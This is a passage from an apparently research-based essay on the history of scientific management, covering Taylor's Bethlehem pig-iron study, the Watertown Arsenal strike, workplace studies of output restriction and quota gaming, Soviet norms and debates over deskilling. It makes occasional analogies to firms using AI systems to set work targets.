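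Gillespie and Wolle chose ten men, nearly all Hungarian, to begin piecework on 16 March. The ten refused and went on working for day wages. That evening a senior manager ordered the dismissal of anyone who would not take the piece rate, and the company dismissed the ten the next day. The trial stopped for nine working days. Then seven men of Irish and Pennsylvania Dutch (German) descent volunteered from another gang. The dismissed men had been threatening anyone who took the work. Five of the seven turned up, loaded about 32 tons each and earned $1.19 each. They did two and a half times the usual work for four cents more than the usual pay. Only three returned the next day.

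One of the three was Noll, a thin man of 135 pounds, who loaded 45.75 tons that day and 55 tons on 4 April. The other two soon dropped out. At the end of their report, Gillespie and Wolle singled Noll out for praise as the only man who had stayed with the piecework gang from the beginning, which is why he became the example. They mentioned no study of 75 men and no shortlist of four.

Recruiting got easier by the middle of May. Gillespie and Wolle thought this was because the company had begun giving injured or tired men light work until they recovered, instead of laying them off. It had also rehired five of the men it had dismissed.

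The surviving daily figures for early June show that Noll, the man Taylor called Schmidt, reached 47½ tons on only five of the eleven days he worked. Taylor claimed that he practically never missed that target. Noll's daily total ranged from 30.7 to 68.3 tons, and his average of 45.9 would have paid about $1.72. Two lesser-known men were steadier, with Auer reaching 47½ tons on eight days out of ten and Simon Conrad on twelve out of thirteen. So a few men could load at Taylor's pace for a fortnight.

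Taylor's story also changed. In the 1903 version of *Shop Management* he mentioned neither Schmidt nor the war, put the gangs at five to twenty men, and gave most of the credit for the timing to an assistant, A. B. Wadleigh. He admitted that the workers and some leading townspeople had strongly opposed piecework. In 1911 he wrote that the managers had a duty to make the change without a strike or a quarrel, and he left out the dismissals. *Letter to the Editor*, a letter on how the 1911 book came about, traces some of the embellishment to Taylor's associate Morris Cooke, who worked up the stories from Taylor's talks "in the manner of a reporter adding color to a dull story". Wrege kept studying the case for decades, and wrote *Frederick W. Taylor's 'Pig Iron Observations' at Bethlehem* (1998) with Regina Greenwood. *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* (2000), which he wrote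 with Richard Hodgetts, relied almost entirely on primary sources and concluded that the anecdote was erroneous.

Gillespie and Wolle recorded about 10,000 tons of iron, compared with Taylor's 80,000. The difference affects whether the study was worth doing, though Harada considers background details of this kind unimportant because the records and the legend agree that the company made the men work far harder. Cutting the labour cost from 9 to 3¾ cents a ton saves $4,200 on 80,000 tons but only $525 on 10,000. The company had to weigh those savings against three months of two investigators' time and the disruption they caused. The study may have lost money on the original pile, although the savings would have continued because the furnaces went on producing iron.

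### Measuring fatigue and measuring steel

Taylor based his case for the task on a law of fatigue, not on the 14-minute trial. He had been looking for such a law since his years at Midvale. He began by paying two strong labourers double wages, telling them that he would dismiss either one who slacked, and having a young college graduate time everything they did. He hoped to express a full day's work in foot-pounds, the engineer's unit of mechanical work. But on some jobs a man was worn out at an eighth of a horsepower, while on others he was no more tired at half a horsepower. Two more series of experiments, the second of which took about three months, had the same result.

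Taylor had discovered that mechanical work was a bad proxy for fatigue, and he stopped using it. He then gave the records to Carl Barth, the engineer who had designed his slide rule for lathes, and Barth found that fatigue depended on how much of the day a man spent holding the load. A first-class man carrying 92-pound pigs could be under load for at most 43 per cent of the day. With half-pigs, he could be under load for 58 per cent. A man standing still with a pig in his arms does no mechanical work but tires about as fast as one who is walking, which is why foot-pounds had been misleading.

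The law gave loaders at Bethlehem less rest than it seems to. Loading 47½ tons meant carrying 1,156 pigs an average of 36 feet. Harada calculates that this took about 252 minutes of a 600-minute day at the walking speed Taylor gave. A loader walked nearly eight miles carrying 92 pounds, and the same distance back. If he came back at the same speed, he had 96 minutes left for lifting, delays and sitting down, or somewhat more if he ran, as the men often did on the plank.

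Wrege and Perroni accused Taylor of making up the rest periods, because the only rest they found was the walk back to the pile. The psychologist Edwin Locke (1982), in *The Ideas of Frederick W. Taylor*, replied that Taylor had defined rest as time free of load, and had also written that the men usually sat down after carrying ten or twenty pigs of iron. By Taylor's numbers, the men had some time to sit down but spent most of their "rest" walking.

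Taylor's results in metal cutting held up much better. According to Drury, the research took 26 years and cost between $150,000 and $200,000. Besides the slide rule, it led to high-speed steel, an alloy that improved cutting tools and made Taylor known as an inventor. In an earlier version of his paper, Locke (1980) adds a steam hammer that Taylor designed after collecting repair records for hammers from all over the world. It ran for years without a breakdown.

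Taylor was as persistent with fatigue as he was with steel, so effort does not explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that steel behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, whereas Taylor's two labourers had a stake in the result. They were earning double pay under threat of dismissal, and he measured what men do in those conditions. He also had an instrument for almost everything that mattered about a cut, but none for tiredness. He wanted to find a pace that a man could keep up for years and still thrive, which he could not observe in three months.

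Mistakes were also easier to see in the machine shop. If the slide rule gave too high a speed, the tool wore out and the machinist knew the same day. Men quit if the fatigue law set too heavy a task, but Taylor could already explain their leaving, because he expected seven men in eight to be unsuited to the work. Those who stayed could do the task, so it looked right. Software that estimates a reasonable pace from the records of current staff could make the same mistake wherever the people who couldn't keep up have already left.

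### The stopwatch at Watertown

The labourers who objected at Bethlehem lost their jobs. Twelve years later a group of government employees objected, and Congress took up their case.

Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts made gun carriages for the army. Taylor had found several sympathizers among army officers, who dealt with industrial problems as much as military ones. According to the Swedish essay *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020), some had tried his system in the arsenals on their own, more or less without resistance from the workers. General William Crozier, the army's chief of ordnance, knew Taylor and wanted the system introduced properly, so he brought in Barth in 1909.

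Barth reorganized the arsenal's tools, machine speeds and routing of work before it began timing jobs and paying bonuses. Crozier reported savings and defended the system from then on. Those savings don't show how much timing jobs contributed, because the arsenal changed its scheduling and equipment in the same years, and in private firms such changes usually produced most of the gain.

In August 1911 Dwight Merrick, a time-study man, began timing the molders in the Watertown Arsenal foundry, who packed the sand molds for castings. Merrick was not a molder himself. *Scientific Management in Action*, by the historian Hugh Aitken, relates that the walkout began when one of the men refused to work while being timed. The arsenal dismissed him, and the other molders left with him and stayed out for about a week.

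The molders may have expected a rate cut, though nobody had yet cut their rates. They also objected to being timed at all, and to being timed by someone who did not know the trade. Aitken faults Taylor's followers for ignoring this emotional side of working life. The machine shop had gone through two years of reorganization without a strike, so workers could apparently accept a good deal of new planning before anyone timed them.

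Organized labour asked Congress to forbid the system in government plants, and a special committee of three congressmen held hearings at which Taylor testified. Drury writes that the committee, in its 1912 report, guardedly approved some features of scientific management and condemned others. The unions kept pressing, and in 1915 Congress barred the army from using its funding to pay anyone to time a worker with a stopwatch or to pay bonuses on top of regular wages. Congress renewed the ban in 1916 and kept it for more than thirty years. Planning rooms, standard tools and cost accounts remained legal.

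That could have been a useful experiment, because it removed the stopwatch and the bonus but left the rest of the system in place. But the United States entered the First World War two years later, and wartime production makes any before-and-after comparison unreliable.

Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, warns that government plants were not typical. Their workers had union ties and political contacts, so grievances were more likely to become open disputes. Watertown is therefore poor evidence of how often Taylor's methods led to strikes, but it may be better evidence of what workers objected to, because the molders risked less by objecting than Bethlehem's labourers did.

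### Hoxie's tour of the shops

Watertown was one plant, and both sides had made up their minds about it. The US Commission on Industrial Relations, which Congress had set up to study labour conflict, wanted a broader view and appointed Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, to investigate. He visited 35 shops in early 1915 and took an adviser from each side, the management consultant Robert Valentine and John Frey, who edited the molders' union journal.

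Hoxie concluded that "scientific" rate-setting did not deserve the name in practice. The person setting a rate had to use judgement in deciding which worker to time, how many readings to take, which of them to throw out, and how much to add for fatigue and delay. Two competent time-study men could set different tasks for the same job, and a manager who wanted a harder task could get one without falsifying any readings. In the Bethlehem figures, a defensible change in one allowance moves the task from 37½ tons to 55. Hoxie also found that the shops differed greatly from each other and from what Taylor had written.

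Taylor died in March 1915, before Hoxie had finished. Taylor's followers rejected the findings as unfair and complained that Hoxie had judged the system by poor examples of it. They had some reason to distrust Frey, whose union had backed the Watertown strikers, although Valentine was there to balance him. The standing of Hoxie's report was also unclear, because the commissioners split over their own final report and his full study came out as a commercial book, not a government document.

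Hoxie's visits were short and he did not choose the shops at random, so his study cannot show how common any abuse was. It is stronger on how people set rates, because an observer can watch someone choose an allowance and the finding does not depend on anyone's account of their motives.

### Taylor's system or partial copies of it

Locke considers most of the criticism of Taylor unjustified, and some of it close to preposterous. He cites field studies to answer the charge that Taylor misunderstood motivation. Individual incentive pay raised performance by a median of 30 per cent, and assigning specific, challenging goals raised it by an average of 16 per cent. Both raised it more than job enrichment or giving workers a say in decisions. Individual task-and-bonus systems, which combine incentive pay and assigned goals as Taylor did, raised it by an average of 40 per cent. Locke also points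 out that Taylor had described work groups restricting output decades before the researchers whom critics credit with the discovery.

These are good answers to the claim that Taylor's methods did not work, but they are less informative about what happened to the work that earned no bonus.

The socialist writer Upton Sinclair complained that workers' pay rose by less than their output. Locke thinks Taylor easily refuted this by noting that managers had found the better methods and paid for the new tools, so they deserved a share of the gains. That argument is fair for the bricklayers' scaffold or the lathes but less convincing for pig iron, where the new equipment was a hook on a plank and most of the extra tonnage came from men carrying more iron.

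Locke responds to the charge that Taylor was dishonest by suggesting that his three accounts of Bethlehem differ mainly in emphasis and that he may have misremembered details such as the tonnage. Locke concedes that Noll was apparently just the man who stuck with the job, but argues that by "first-class" Taylor meant willing as well as able, and that Noll was certainly willing. Poor memory could explain a wrong tonnage, but it less easily explains Taylor's description of a careful study of 75 men that Gillespie and Wolle never mentioned.

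Locke blames rate-cutting on followers who took shortcuts, against Taylor's explicit warnings. Nelson's 1974 article partly supports him. It concludes that what firms installed had only a "superficial resemblance" to the system Taylor and his disciples described, and was mainly a response to problems of coordinating a factory. If so, the results at any one of these firms, good or bad, are weak evidence about Taylor's full design. The same caution applies to later critics, such as the Marxist writer Harry Braverman, who read Taylor's books as a guide to what managers do.

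But poor copies do not explain all the trouble. Nelson names two government plants where there was a thorough effort to install the system: Watertown, under one of Taylor's closest associates, and the Mare Island shipyard in California, under his chief follower in the navy. Workers struck at both. Locke repeats Taylor's claim that there were virtually no strikes in plants where Taylor himself applied the system, which may be true if the refusal at Bethlehem does not count as one. Gillespie and Wolle had let the ten men there keep working for day wages to avoid a strike, and the company then fired the men.

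The dependence on judgement was also there under Taylor himself, before any careless imitators. He was in charge at Bethlehem when Gillespie and Wolle deducted their 40 per cent. Locke himself grants that nobody has found a final solution to the partly subjective elements of time study, such as fatigue allowances, and that workers still resist it, mostly where they don't trust the managers.

Rate-cutting is different, because a firm could in principle have run Taylor's system without it. Nelson blames many of the disputes on managers who could not resist using time study for quick savings. Once the consultants left, nobody was there to stop them. Taylor had wanted three or four years for a full reorganization, but few consultants could ask a client for that much time. Charles Bedaux, among the most successful of the later consultants, promised to save a client more than he charged. His men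 worked fast, timed the jobs and put in an incentive wage. Barth failed as a consultant, although he could do the difficult technical parts.

Buyers of Taylor's system tended to choose its cheap, quick parts over the safeguards, which were slow and expensive. Taylor can't be blamed for every firm that cut piece rates, but anyone predicting the effects of a management system has to consider the version firms will buy. Firms buying AI systems to redesign their work will probably be under the same pressure, since installing a dashboard and setting targets is quicker than carefully studying what the targets leave out.

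### Whose records survive

All of this rests on a few well-documented cases. Of the businesses that Taylor's associates reorganized, historians know most about the ones that produced a lawsuit, a strike, a hearing or a large collection of letters. Plants where the system worked smoothly, or where workers put up with it without protest, are less likely to have left many records.

Nearly every witness also had a stake in the account they gave. Gillespie and Wolle were reporting to the people who had told them to introduce piecework. Crozier was defending his own decision, and the molders were defending their strike. Even the evidence on Noll's health comes from Taylor's side. When critics raised the subject, an associate of Taylor's traced Noll, who was working as a teamster, and found what ExplorePAHistory calls a "pliant doctor" to pronounce him healthy. Taylor paid $50 for this service.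 Noll died in 1925, aged 53, and the records do not show whether handling pig iron contributed to his death.

None of these cases has a proper comparison group. Isolating the effect of the piece rate at Bethlehem would have required a second gang of similar men on the old day wage, with the same hook on the plank and one man to a car. Gillespie and Wolle were ordered to set a piece rate and had no reason to pay for a second gang.

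## Observers and interviews on withheld output and gamed quotas

Gillespie and Wolle watched the pig-iron loaders for the company, so a man who could carry more had good reason to hide it from them. Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by taking factory jobs or by sitting with one group of workers for months.

### Restriction without a union

Managers usually blamed unions for output restriction. Stanley Mathewson, who ran the Chamber of Commerce in Springfield, Ohio, wanted to know whether workers without a union also restricted output. He took eleven jobs in two industrial centres, and six other workers sent him reports from elsewhere. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) summary of his book, he also drew on interviews with about 350 workers and 65 executives, and recorded 223 cases in 105 establishments. He left out ordinary laziness and counted only cases where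 the intent to restrict was clear.

In one department of a large tyre plant, workers on piece rates pushed their earnings up to $12 a day. The company immediately cut the rate, and from then on they kept their earnings to $7. In another department, the company paid 10 cents a piece, up to $9 a day. "When we have built our 90 pieces, we literally quit," one man said. Some workers invented quicker methods, hid them from the firm and used them to finish early. Others kept a "bank" of finished pieces to hand in on a bad day. When one gang miscounted and reported about 5 per cent more than it had meant to, the time-study man immediately cut the rates.

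Workers had reason to withhold output even without piece rates. A man who inspected roller bearings for a time wage found that whenever he met a demand for another hundred a day, his managers asked for a hundred more. They did not press colleagues who had never inspected as many.

Most of the executives thought restriction was not a problem in their plants. About 20 per cent called it negligible, and about 65 per cent said they had ended or nearly ended it, usually with a group bonus. Yet Mathewson had collected many of his cases in those same plants. The executives would not necessarily have noticed the problem from their profits either, since Taylor had observed that poor shop management does not hurt dividends in an industry where every firm is equally badly managed.

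One executive openly defended rate cuts. He said that if drill-press operators could double their earnings, they would make as much as toolmakers, and nobody would spend years learning toolmaking. He was protecting the pay gap between the two jobs, so more accurate timing of the drill press would not have changed his mind.

### Fourteen men at Hawthorne

Researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne works, near Chicago, had heard in interviews that groups of workers controlled their own pace. A study of men wiring banks of telephone switching equipment then confirmed it (Franke, 1978). According to *Management and the Worker の概要*, Kurata's 倉田 summary of the researchers' book, they watched 14 men (nine wiremen, three solderers and two inspectors) from November 1931 to May 1932, and deliberately changed nothing once the men were at work in the observation room.

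The company paid the men in the room as a group for their total output and divided the money according to each man's hourly rate. With equal rates, a man who added a dollar to the group's earnings would have taken home about seven cents of it. The men pressed fast colleagues to slow down, though managers had expected them to press slow ones to speed up. They held to a ceiling of 6,000 to 6,600 connections a day, called a man who did too much a "rate buster", and sometimes hit him on the arm. They also enforced a minimum, calling a man who did too little a "chiseler".

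All the men stopped before the end of the shift, and those with the highest output generally stopped earliest. Their scores on tests of skill and knowledge bore no relation to how much they produced. The wiremen reported more than they had made on some days and less on others, and claimed time for delays they had exaggerated or invented, so their hourly output looked almost the same every week. Most of the men said they could easily do more, but nobody tested this, so their real capacity is unknown.

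The group chief, the supervisor closest to the men, knew they were restricting output and kept it from the foreman. When the foreman came in, the men stopped talking and got on with their work.

The researchers explained all this mainly by the men's loyalty to the group. The men grew more worried about unemployment after the beginning of 1932, but observers had found similar behaviour in 1929, when business was at its peak. The company also had a reputation for never cutting a piece rate. John Mills, an engineer who had spent five years in the Bell telephone company's personnel department, later wrote that this was true only in a narrow sense. When a job paid too well, engineers redesigned it and the firm set new terms. If Mills was right, the wiremen had more to fear than the company's policy implied.

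### Eleven months at a drill

*Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (Roy, 2000), a French translation of a 1952 article, gives the fullest figures. Donald Roy, a sociology student at the University of Chicago, operated a radial drill in a machine shop for eleven months in 1944 and 1945. He told neither the managers nor the other operators that he was studying them, and he wrote his notes from memory each night.

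Drill operators earned piece rates, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. Roy's piecework earnings fell into two clusters with little in between. He reached 85 cents in about half of his 1,351 piecework hours. In 74 per cent of those hours he made between $1.25 and $1.34, and he went above that for only an hour and a half in ten months. In the other half, his output was most often worth between 35 and 54 cents an hour. The same two clusters appeared in his first four months and in the next six, so they did not arise because he was still learning the job.

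They came from the way operators handled a job from the day it arrived. A new job had no price until someone timed it, and operators worked slowly until then. Al McCann, who was setting up machines at the time, gave Roy drill speeds that seemed too low. The man at the next machine thought they were still too fast, and warned Roy that time-study men compared the day's output record with the speed they saw while timing, so an operator had to keep both low. On one gear part Roy made 64 pieces in a day before it had a price. The next day, at $7.95 a hundred, he made 150 in seven and a half hours.

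Once a job had a price, the operator tried it for an hour or so. If it could pay well, he worked hard until he had made about $10 for the day, then dawdled or sat down. Jack Starkey, one of the best drillers, had told Roy at the start that if he turned in $1.50 an hour, the methods department would be there the next day and would halve the price. Starkey knew of two men who had raced each other to $1.65 an hour and had their price halved. The department could reopen any price by changing a drill size or some detail of the set-up.

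If a job looked likely to pay less than about a dollar an hour, the operator gave up on it and took the guaranteed 85 cents. McCann once asked Roy how many pieces an hour would bring in $1.20, and slowed down immediately when he heard it was 18 or 19. A small difference in price could therefore change output a lot. In Roy's example, a man who finds he can make $1.00 on a job pushes on to $1.25, but he drops to a 50-cent pace on a job that offers 95 cents.

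Roy estimated the time lost in several ways:

| Work | Comparison | Hours lost in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Well-paid jobs, March to August | Time Roy recorded as idle | 1.4 |
| Twenty jobs that could beat the ceiling | The ceiling against his best tested pace | 2.9 |
| Hinge bases, four other operators | Their slowdown against one man's later pace | 3.5 |
| Gear part | The day before it had a price against the day after | 4.8 |

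The ceiling made sense for the operators. At his best pace on those twenty jobs, Roy could have averaged $2.01 an hour, earning his $10 in five hours and resting for three. Working all eight hours would have earned him $16, but if the firm had then halved the price per piece, the same work would have paid $8. Compared with stopping at $10, he would have gained $6 once, then lost $2 and three hours' rest on every later day he did the job.

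Workers could also bargain by working slowly on a badly paid job. For about nine months, the men on Starkey's machine made only two or three hinge bases an hour because they considered 23 cents apiece too little. The methods department replied that the parts went into jacks that sold for $14. The department eventually raised the price to 28 cents and then 31, but the men held out for 35. McCann thought he could make at most one every 16 minutes, just under four an hour. Then he got bored, raised the machine's speed from 95 to 130, and found the job easy. Soon he was finishing a day's worth in six hours, at more than five an hour.

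At the original 23 cents, that pace would have paid $1.23 an hour, almost exactly the ceiling. Unless the tooling had improved in the meantime, the men had spent nine months fighting over a job that could have paid well all along. In the ratchet models, the worker knows what he can do and the firm does not, but here neither knew, because nobody had tried the higher speed. They might have worked it out from the properties of the metal and the tool, using a calculation like the one behind Barth's slide rule.

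The idle time was hardly a secret, so better monitoring would not have revealed much about it either. Roy sat near his machine for four hours one evening in April, and none of the bosses seemed to mind.

### Treating the quota as a game

The sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job in the same firm in 1974, after a larger company had bought it, and described it in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). He found operators still capping their output, banking pieces and complaining about bad rates. But as a Marxist, he was puzzled that they worked as hard as they did.

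Burawoy answered that the operators treated "making out", which meant earning a good bonus, as a game. They planned their shifts around it and judged each other by how well they played. It made dull hours pass faster. People seldom question the rules of a game while they are playing it, so the operators came to accept a quota system they had not designed. On Burawoy's account, the small evasions that Roy counted as lost time also helped keep the shop running.

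The game depended on some uncertainty about the result, because an operator lost interest if the quota was out of reach or too easy to fail. An AI system that corrected every badly set rate might improve the game, since the quota would be worth trying for on more jobs. A system that also took away the banked pieces and spare hours might end the game, and the firm would then have to give people another reason to put in the effort. Burawoy's evidence for consent is weaker than Roy's evidence on hours, because it rests on his own experience and his interpretation of the men around him.

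### Quotas for a whole economy

Taylor's ideas also took hold in Soviet Russia, which had abolished private employers. Lenin had attacked Taylorism before the First World War as a way to squeeze more out of workers, but in 1918 he called on the new state to study and teach it. Aleksei Gastev, a poet and former metalworker, founded the Central Institute of Labour in Moscow to do so. Soviet factories widely used piece rates and output norms.

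In August 1935 the miner Aleksei Stakhanov cut 102 tons of coal in one shift, against a norm of about seven. Two men propped up the roof behind him, a job that miners normally had to stop cutting to do themselves. Divided among the three men, the record comes to 34 tons each, still almost five times the norm. Some of that was a real gain from dividing the work better, but the authorities publicized the record as one man's feat and urged workers in other industries to match it. In 1936 the government raised norms across industry. Workers who had broken no records now had to do more for the same pay, much as Starkey would have predicted, and some threatened or attacked the record-breakers.

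Factory managers also gamed their targets. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the American economist Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers who had left the country. They told him that managers understated what their plants could make and kept some capacity in reserve to avoid a harder plan the next time. Managers also changed the mix of products to suit the target. If the plan counted tons, they could meet it faster by making heavy goods, whatever customers needed. (Employees ranked by how much they use AI tools can similarly favor tasks that raise their usage.) Because bonuses depended on meeting the plan by a deadline, factories often idled early in the month and rushed at the end, which did some harm to quality and to the machines.

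A planned economy is a poor model of a whole company in a competitive market. Soviet customers often had to take whatever a factory made, while a private firm that ships the wrong goods loses sales. Soviet managers also risked arrest, which could make hiding a reserve both more dangerous and more necessary. Berliner's informants had left the country and may have had more complaints than those who stayed. Soviet industrial output also grew rapidly during the 1930s despite the gaming.

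The comparison is closer inside a large organization. A department that serves other departments often has captive customers, and headquarters sets its targets partly from the department's own reports. An AI system that set targets for hundreds of departments would depend on similar reports unless it could check them independently. Replacing the workers with AI agents would not remove this problem as long as human managers were still accountable for meeting the targets.

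### Whether workers were right to hold back

Most of these researchers counted withheld output as a loss. According to Talking About Organizations, the sociologist Tom Lupton suspected that earlier studies were biased in favour of management and treated its goals as beyond question, so he worked for six months in each of two factories in 1955 and 1956. William Leiserson, an economist who contributed to Mathewson's book, had already seen no reason why workers alone should supply as much as they could at any price, since manufacturers cut production when prices fell and the government was advising farmers to plant less.

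The case that restriction protected pay is fairly strong. Much of the evidence for rate cuts is shop-floor talk, and Roy cautioned that this talk did not prove that fear of cuts caused the ceiling. But one older operator told him that the price of one of his own jobs had fallen from $35 to $19.50 per hundred, and some of Mathewson's executives admitted cutting rates. Restriction may also have protected slower colleagues, who feared losing their jobs if the pace rose.

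The evidence that output ceilings protected workers' health is thinner and mixed. A ceiling gave Roy time to sit down on good jobs. But his legs ached on a slow day spent waiting for a price, although he had not worked hard, and McCann said idling all evening was driving him crazy. Mathewson believed most workers hated restricting output, and especially the tricks they used to hide it. The ceiling probably did more for people's health in heavy work like loading pig iron, where the alternative was exhaustion.

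The amount of lost output is also less certain than Roy's table suggests. An executive in Mathewson's study planned for 25,000 units a month and bought material for that number, so faster workers would have run out of parts. But where a firm could have sold more, both the workers and the firm lost. Roy estimated that because of the ceiling, he lost about $6 a day on his twenty best jobs and the plant lost almost three hours of drilling.

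A promise not to cut rates could not easily have prevented this. Henry Dennison, a manufacturer who also contributed to Mathewson's book, warned that even the most earnest promise loses all effect once workers can read a single case as a breach. Software that keeps adjusting its standards would give workers many cases to read as breaches, even if most of the adjustments were fair.

### How far the observers' figures reach

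Roy's hours come from one man at one machine. He judged himself about average, with four better drillers and seven worse ones on his shift, and his best speeds came from short trials. He took part in the operators' struggle with management indifferently at first, but became committed to it. He did not measure the time operators lost waiting for tools and inspectors, or the effect of managers' constant new rules, which he thought reduced output. At Hawthorne, the 14 men knew someone was watching them. Mathewson covered far more workplaces, but he was looking for restriction, and admitted that "people usually find what they seek". He did not try to measure how common restriction was, or compare it with the unpaid overtime he knew other workers put in.

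These studies also don't show whether a pay scheme raised output on balance. Even under the $10 ceiling, Roy could have made about 126 pieces of his gear part a day, almost double the 64 he made on the first day, before the part had a price. But he had held that day's output down because he knew a price was coming, so some of the apparent gain from piece rates was only the end of a slowdown that the piece-rate system had itself encouraged.

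## Studies of lost skill and unwritten knowledge

The machine operators whom Roy and Burawoy joined could hold back output partly because they knew their work better than their managers did. Taylor had hoped to end that advantage by moving the knowledge into a planning department. Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers had largely succeeded, at the workers' expense. In his account, managers gather what workers know and turn it into rules. They then keep the planning for themselves, which he called separating conception from execution, and use their monopoly of knowledge to control each step of the work.

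Braverman thought managers did this partly for control. If workers plan a job themselves, they also decide how fast it goes, and an employer who has paid for a day of their time cannot be sure how much work will get done. The other motive was cheaper labour, an idea he traced to the English mathematician Charles Babbage. Suppose a job takes ten hours, but only two of them need a machinist, who earns 40 cents an hour. A labourer earning 20 cents an hour could do the rest. A machinist doing the whole job costs $4.00. Splitting it between the two costs $2.40, which is 40 per cent less, even though the job still takes ten hours of labour.

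People use "deskilling" to describe three different losses, all of which can be seen in the same example. The labourer's job needs less skill than the machinist's did. The machinist still has his skill, although he may lose some of it if the firm moves him to other work. The firm loses the knowledge only if he leaves and nobody else has it. Evidence of one loss is not evidence of the other two, and Braverman wrote mostly about the first, the loss of skill in jobs.

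### Whether jobs came to need less skill

American steelmaking between 1890 and 1910 fits his account in part. *Origins of the job structure in the steel industry* (Stone, 2010) describes mills where skilled men had decided how to make the steel and often hired their own helpers. After the Carnegie company broke their union at Homestead in 1892, steel firms installed machines that did much of the skilled men's heating and rolling and much of the labourers' lifting. Semi-skilled machine operators replaced both groups. Skilled men's daily earnings fell by as much as 70 per cent, while the hourly pay of unskilled men rose about 20 per cent.

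Stone infers the change in skill from these wages because there are no hard figures on the jobs. This inference is risky, since the defeat of the union would have lowered skilled men's pay even if their work had stayed the same.

Taylor had pointed to labourers who moved up in this way. Braverman replied that such promotions hide a long decline. He argued that many of the new workers came from farms and had never known the craft version of the job, and that over a few generations people's standard for what counts as skilled work falls. This is plausible, but it makes his thesis hard to test, because a defender can attribute any recorded rise in skill to lower standards.

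Whether office work got worse can depend on whether one counts jobs or people, as Braverman's dispute with the French sociologist Michel Crozier shows. Crozier conceded that most French office jobs had become duller and worse paid between 1920 and 1962. But he estimated that the 600,000 men who worked in offices in 1920 had about as many successors among supervisors and highly qualified staff. Women who would once have been labourers, seamstresses or maids filled many of the routine jobs. Braverman thought this argument excused bad jobs by pointing to people with fewer choices. Both could be right on the facts, since the average office job can get worse even if few people move to a worse job than they had.

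*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) reviews other Marxists' complaints that Braverman romanticized craft work and treated workers as passive, although Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that he had answered the charge of nostalgia in his introduction. Another Marxist critic, the economist Andrew Friedman, argued that managers also use "responsible autonomy", leaving workers some discretion in the hope that they will use it for the firm. If he is right, letting workers decide some of their own methods can sometimes give managers more control over results.

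Long-run studies do not show the steady decline Braverman expected either. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (Shirangi and Pittinsky, 2026) cites research finding that workers' autonomy and the variety of skills they use have tended to increase over time. It also cites a study finding that demand for cognitive skills grew strongly from 1980 to 2000 and then declined. But these are averages, which can rise even while a particular trade loses most of its skilled work.

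### Two ways to automate a machinist

The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) studies machinists, whose trade Taylor had learned. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate a machine tool. Under numerical control, which Noble compares to a Jacquard loom run by punched cards, a programmer worked from a drawing and wrote out every movement as instructions on punched tape. Under record-playback, which he compares to a player piano, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them. The recording included small adjustments that the machinist made without thinking, such as allowing for a worn tool, so nobody had to put them into words.

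General Electric demonstrated record-playback in 1947. It could reproduce a machinist's movements to within a thousandth of an inch without a computer or programmer. But the company stopped promoting it after accepting a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control equipment in 1949.

Noble's main explanation is that managers disliked leaving programming to machinists. The company had lost a bitter strike in 1946, and stoppages over the pace of work continued for years. Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on the project, recalled that managers preferred numerical control because "they could sit in their offices, write down what they wanted" and tell someone to do it. One machinery engineer put his objection to record-playback as "Do what I say, not what I do". In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant with the Trades Union Congress, found that machinists in Britain kept control of automatic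 machines, and their old pay scale, only where firms used record-playback or another manual way of programming.

But Noble also reports other reasons for the choice. Small errors in the recording added to errors in the playback. The system could copy only what a machinist could do by hand, and the Air Force, which was paying for much of the development, wanted parts too complex to make that way. General Electric tried to sell it only to machine-tool builders, who did not want to make their existing designs obsolete, so the small shops it might have suited best hardly heard of it. Some of the testimony about control comes from people recalling events from about thirty years earlier.

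Record-playback became the usual way to program industrial robots, so managers did not always object to using a worker's recorded skill. Its promoters also expected it to save on skilled labour. Harry Palmer, a manager at General Electric, called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", which would let the firm hire cheaper people to run the other machines. Had it succeeded in machine shops, a few machinists would have kept an important role and many others would still have lost skilled work. Noble's evidence shows that the wish for control influenced the choice, but not that it mattered more than cost or accuracy.

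### What the tapes left out

Managers who bought numerically controlled machines often expected that almost anyone could run them. At its aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, General Electric put operators of the new lathes two pay grades below operators of ordinary lathes, though both often made the same parts. New employees took the jobs and transferred to better-paid ones as soon as they could, so few learned the machines properly. The programmers had little or no experience of machining. The plant produced a lot of scrap, and the expensive machines often stood idle. Managers pressed the operators harder, and in 1964 a walkout over the pay grade grew to about six hundred people and lasted a week.

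John Glavin, who ran a $300,000 boring mill for Westinghouse in Pennsylvania, once had a control tape that skipped the 40th of its 80 positions. Getting the programmer to correct it would have taken about two hours, so he put in the missing step himself. On another job, the programmer had told the table to move while a two-inch drill was seven inches inside the part. The machine threw the drill fifty feet and knocked off a helper's hat. After that, Glavin made sure he understood the tapes, although officially operators did not need to read them.

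At Lynn, the company changed course only after a period of poor parts, low output and conflict on the shop floor. It then gave operators more responsibility, partly to learn from them how to get the most out of the equipment, and promoted machinists into programming. It could still learn from people who knew how to cut metal because they still worked there.

Lynn may not have been typical. Noble's book had what the Society for the History of Technology calls a "distinctly polarized reception". In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner and Fallows both objected to his account of deskilling. Kuttner, who ran a company that sold these systems, wrote that big aerospace plants had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines, and that in small job shops the effect was the opposite of deskilling. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because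 in a small shop the same person may well both program the machine and run it.

Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) ran a broader test in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, studying the computerized successors of these machines in seven metalworking industries. They estimated each industry's exposure from the tools it used in 1958 and how early toolmakers abroad computerized each kind of tool, so the estimate didn't depend on which firms had chosen to buy. More exposed industries became more productive and employed more people overall, because they gained more jobs for college graduates than they lost for less-educated workers.

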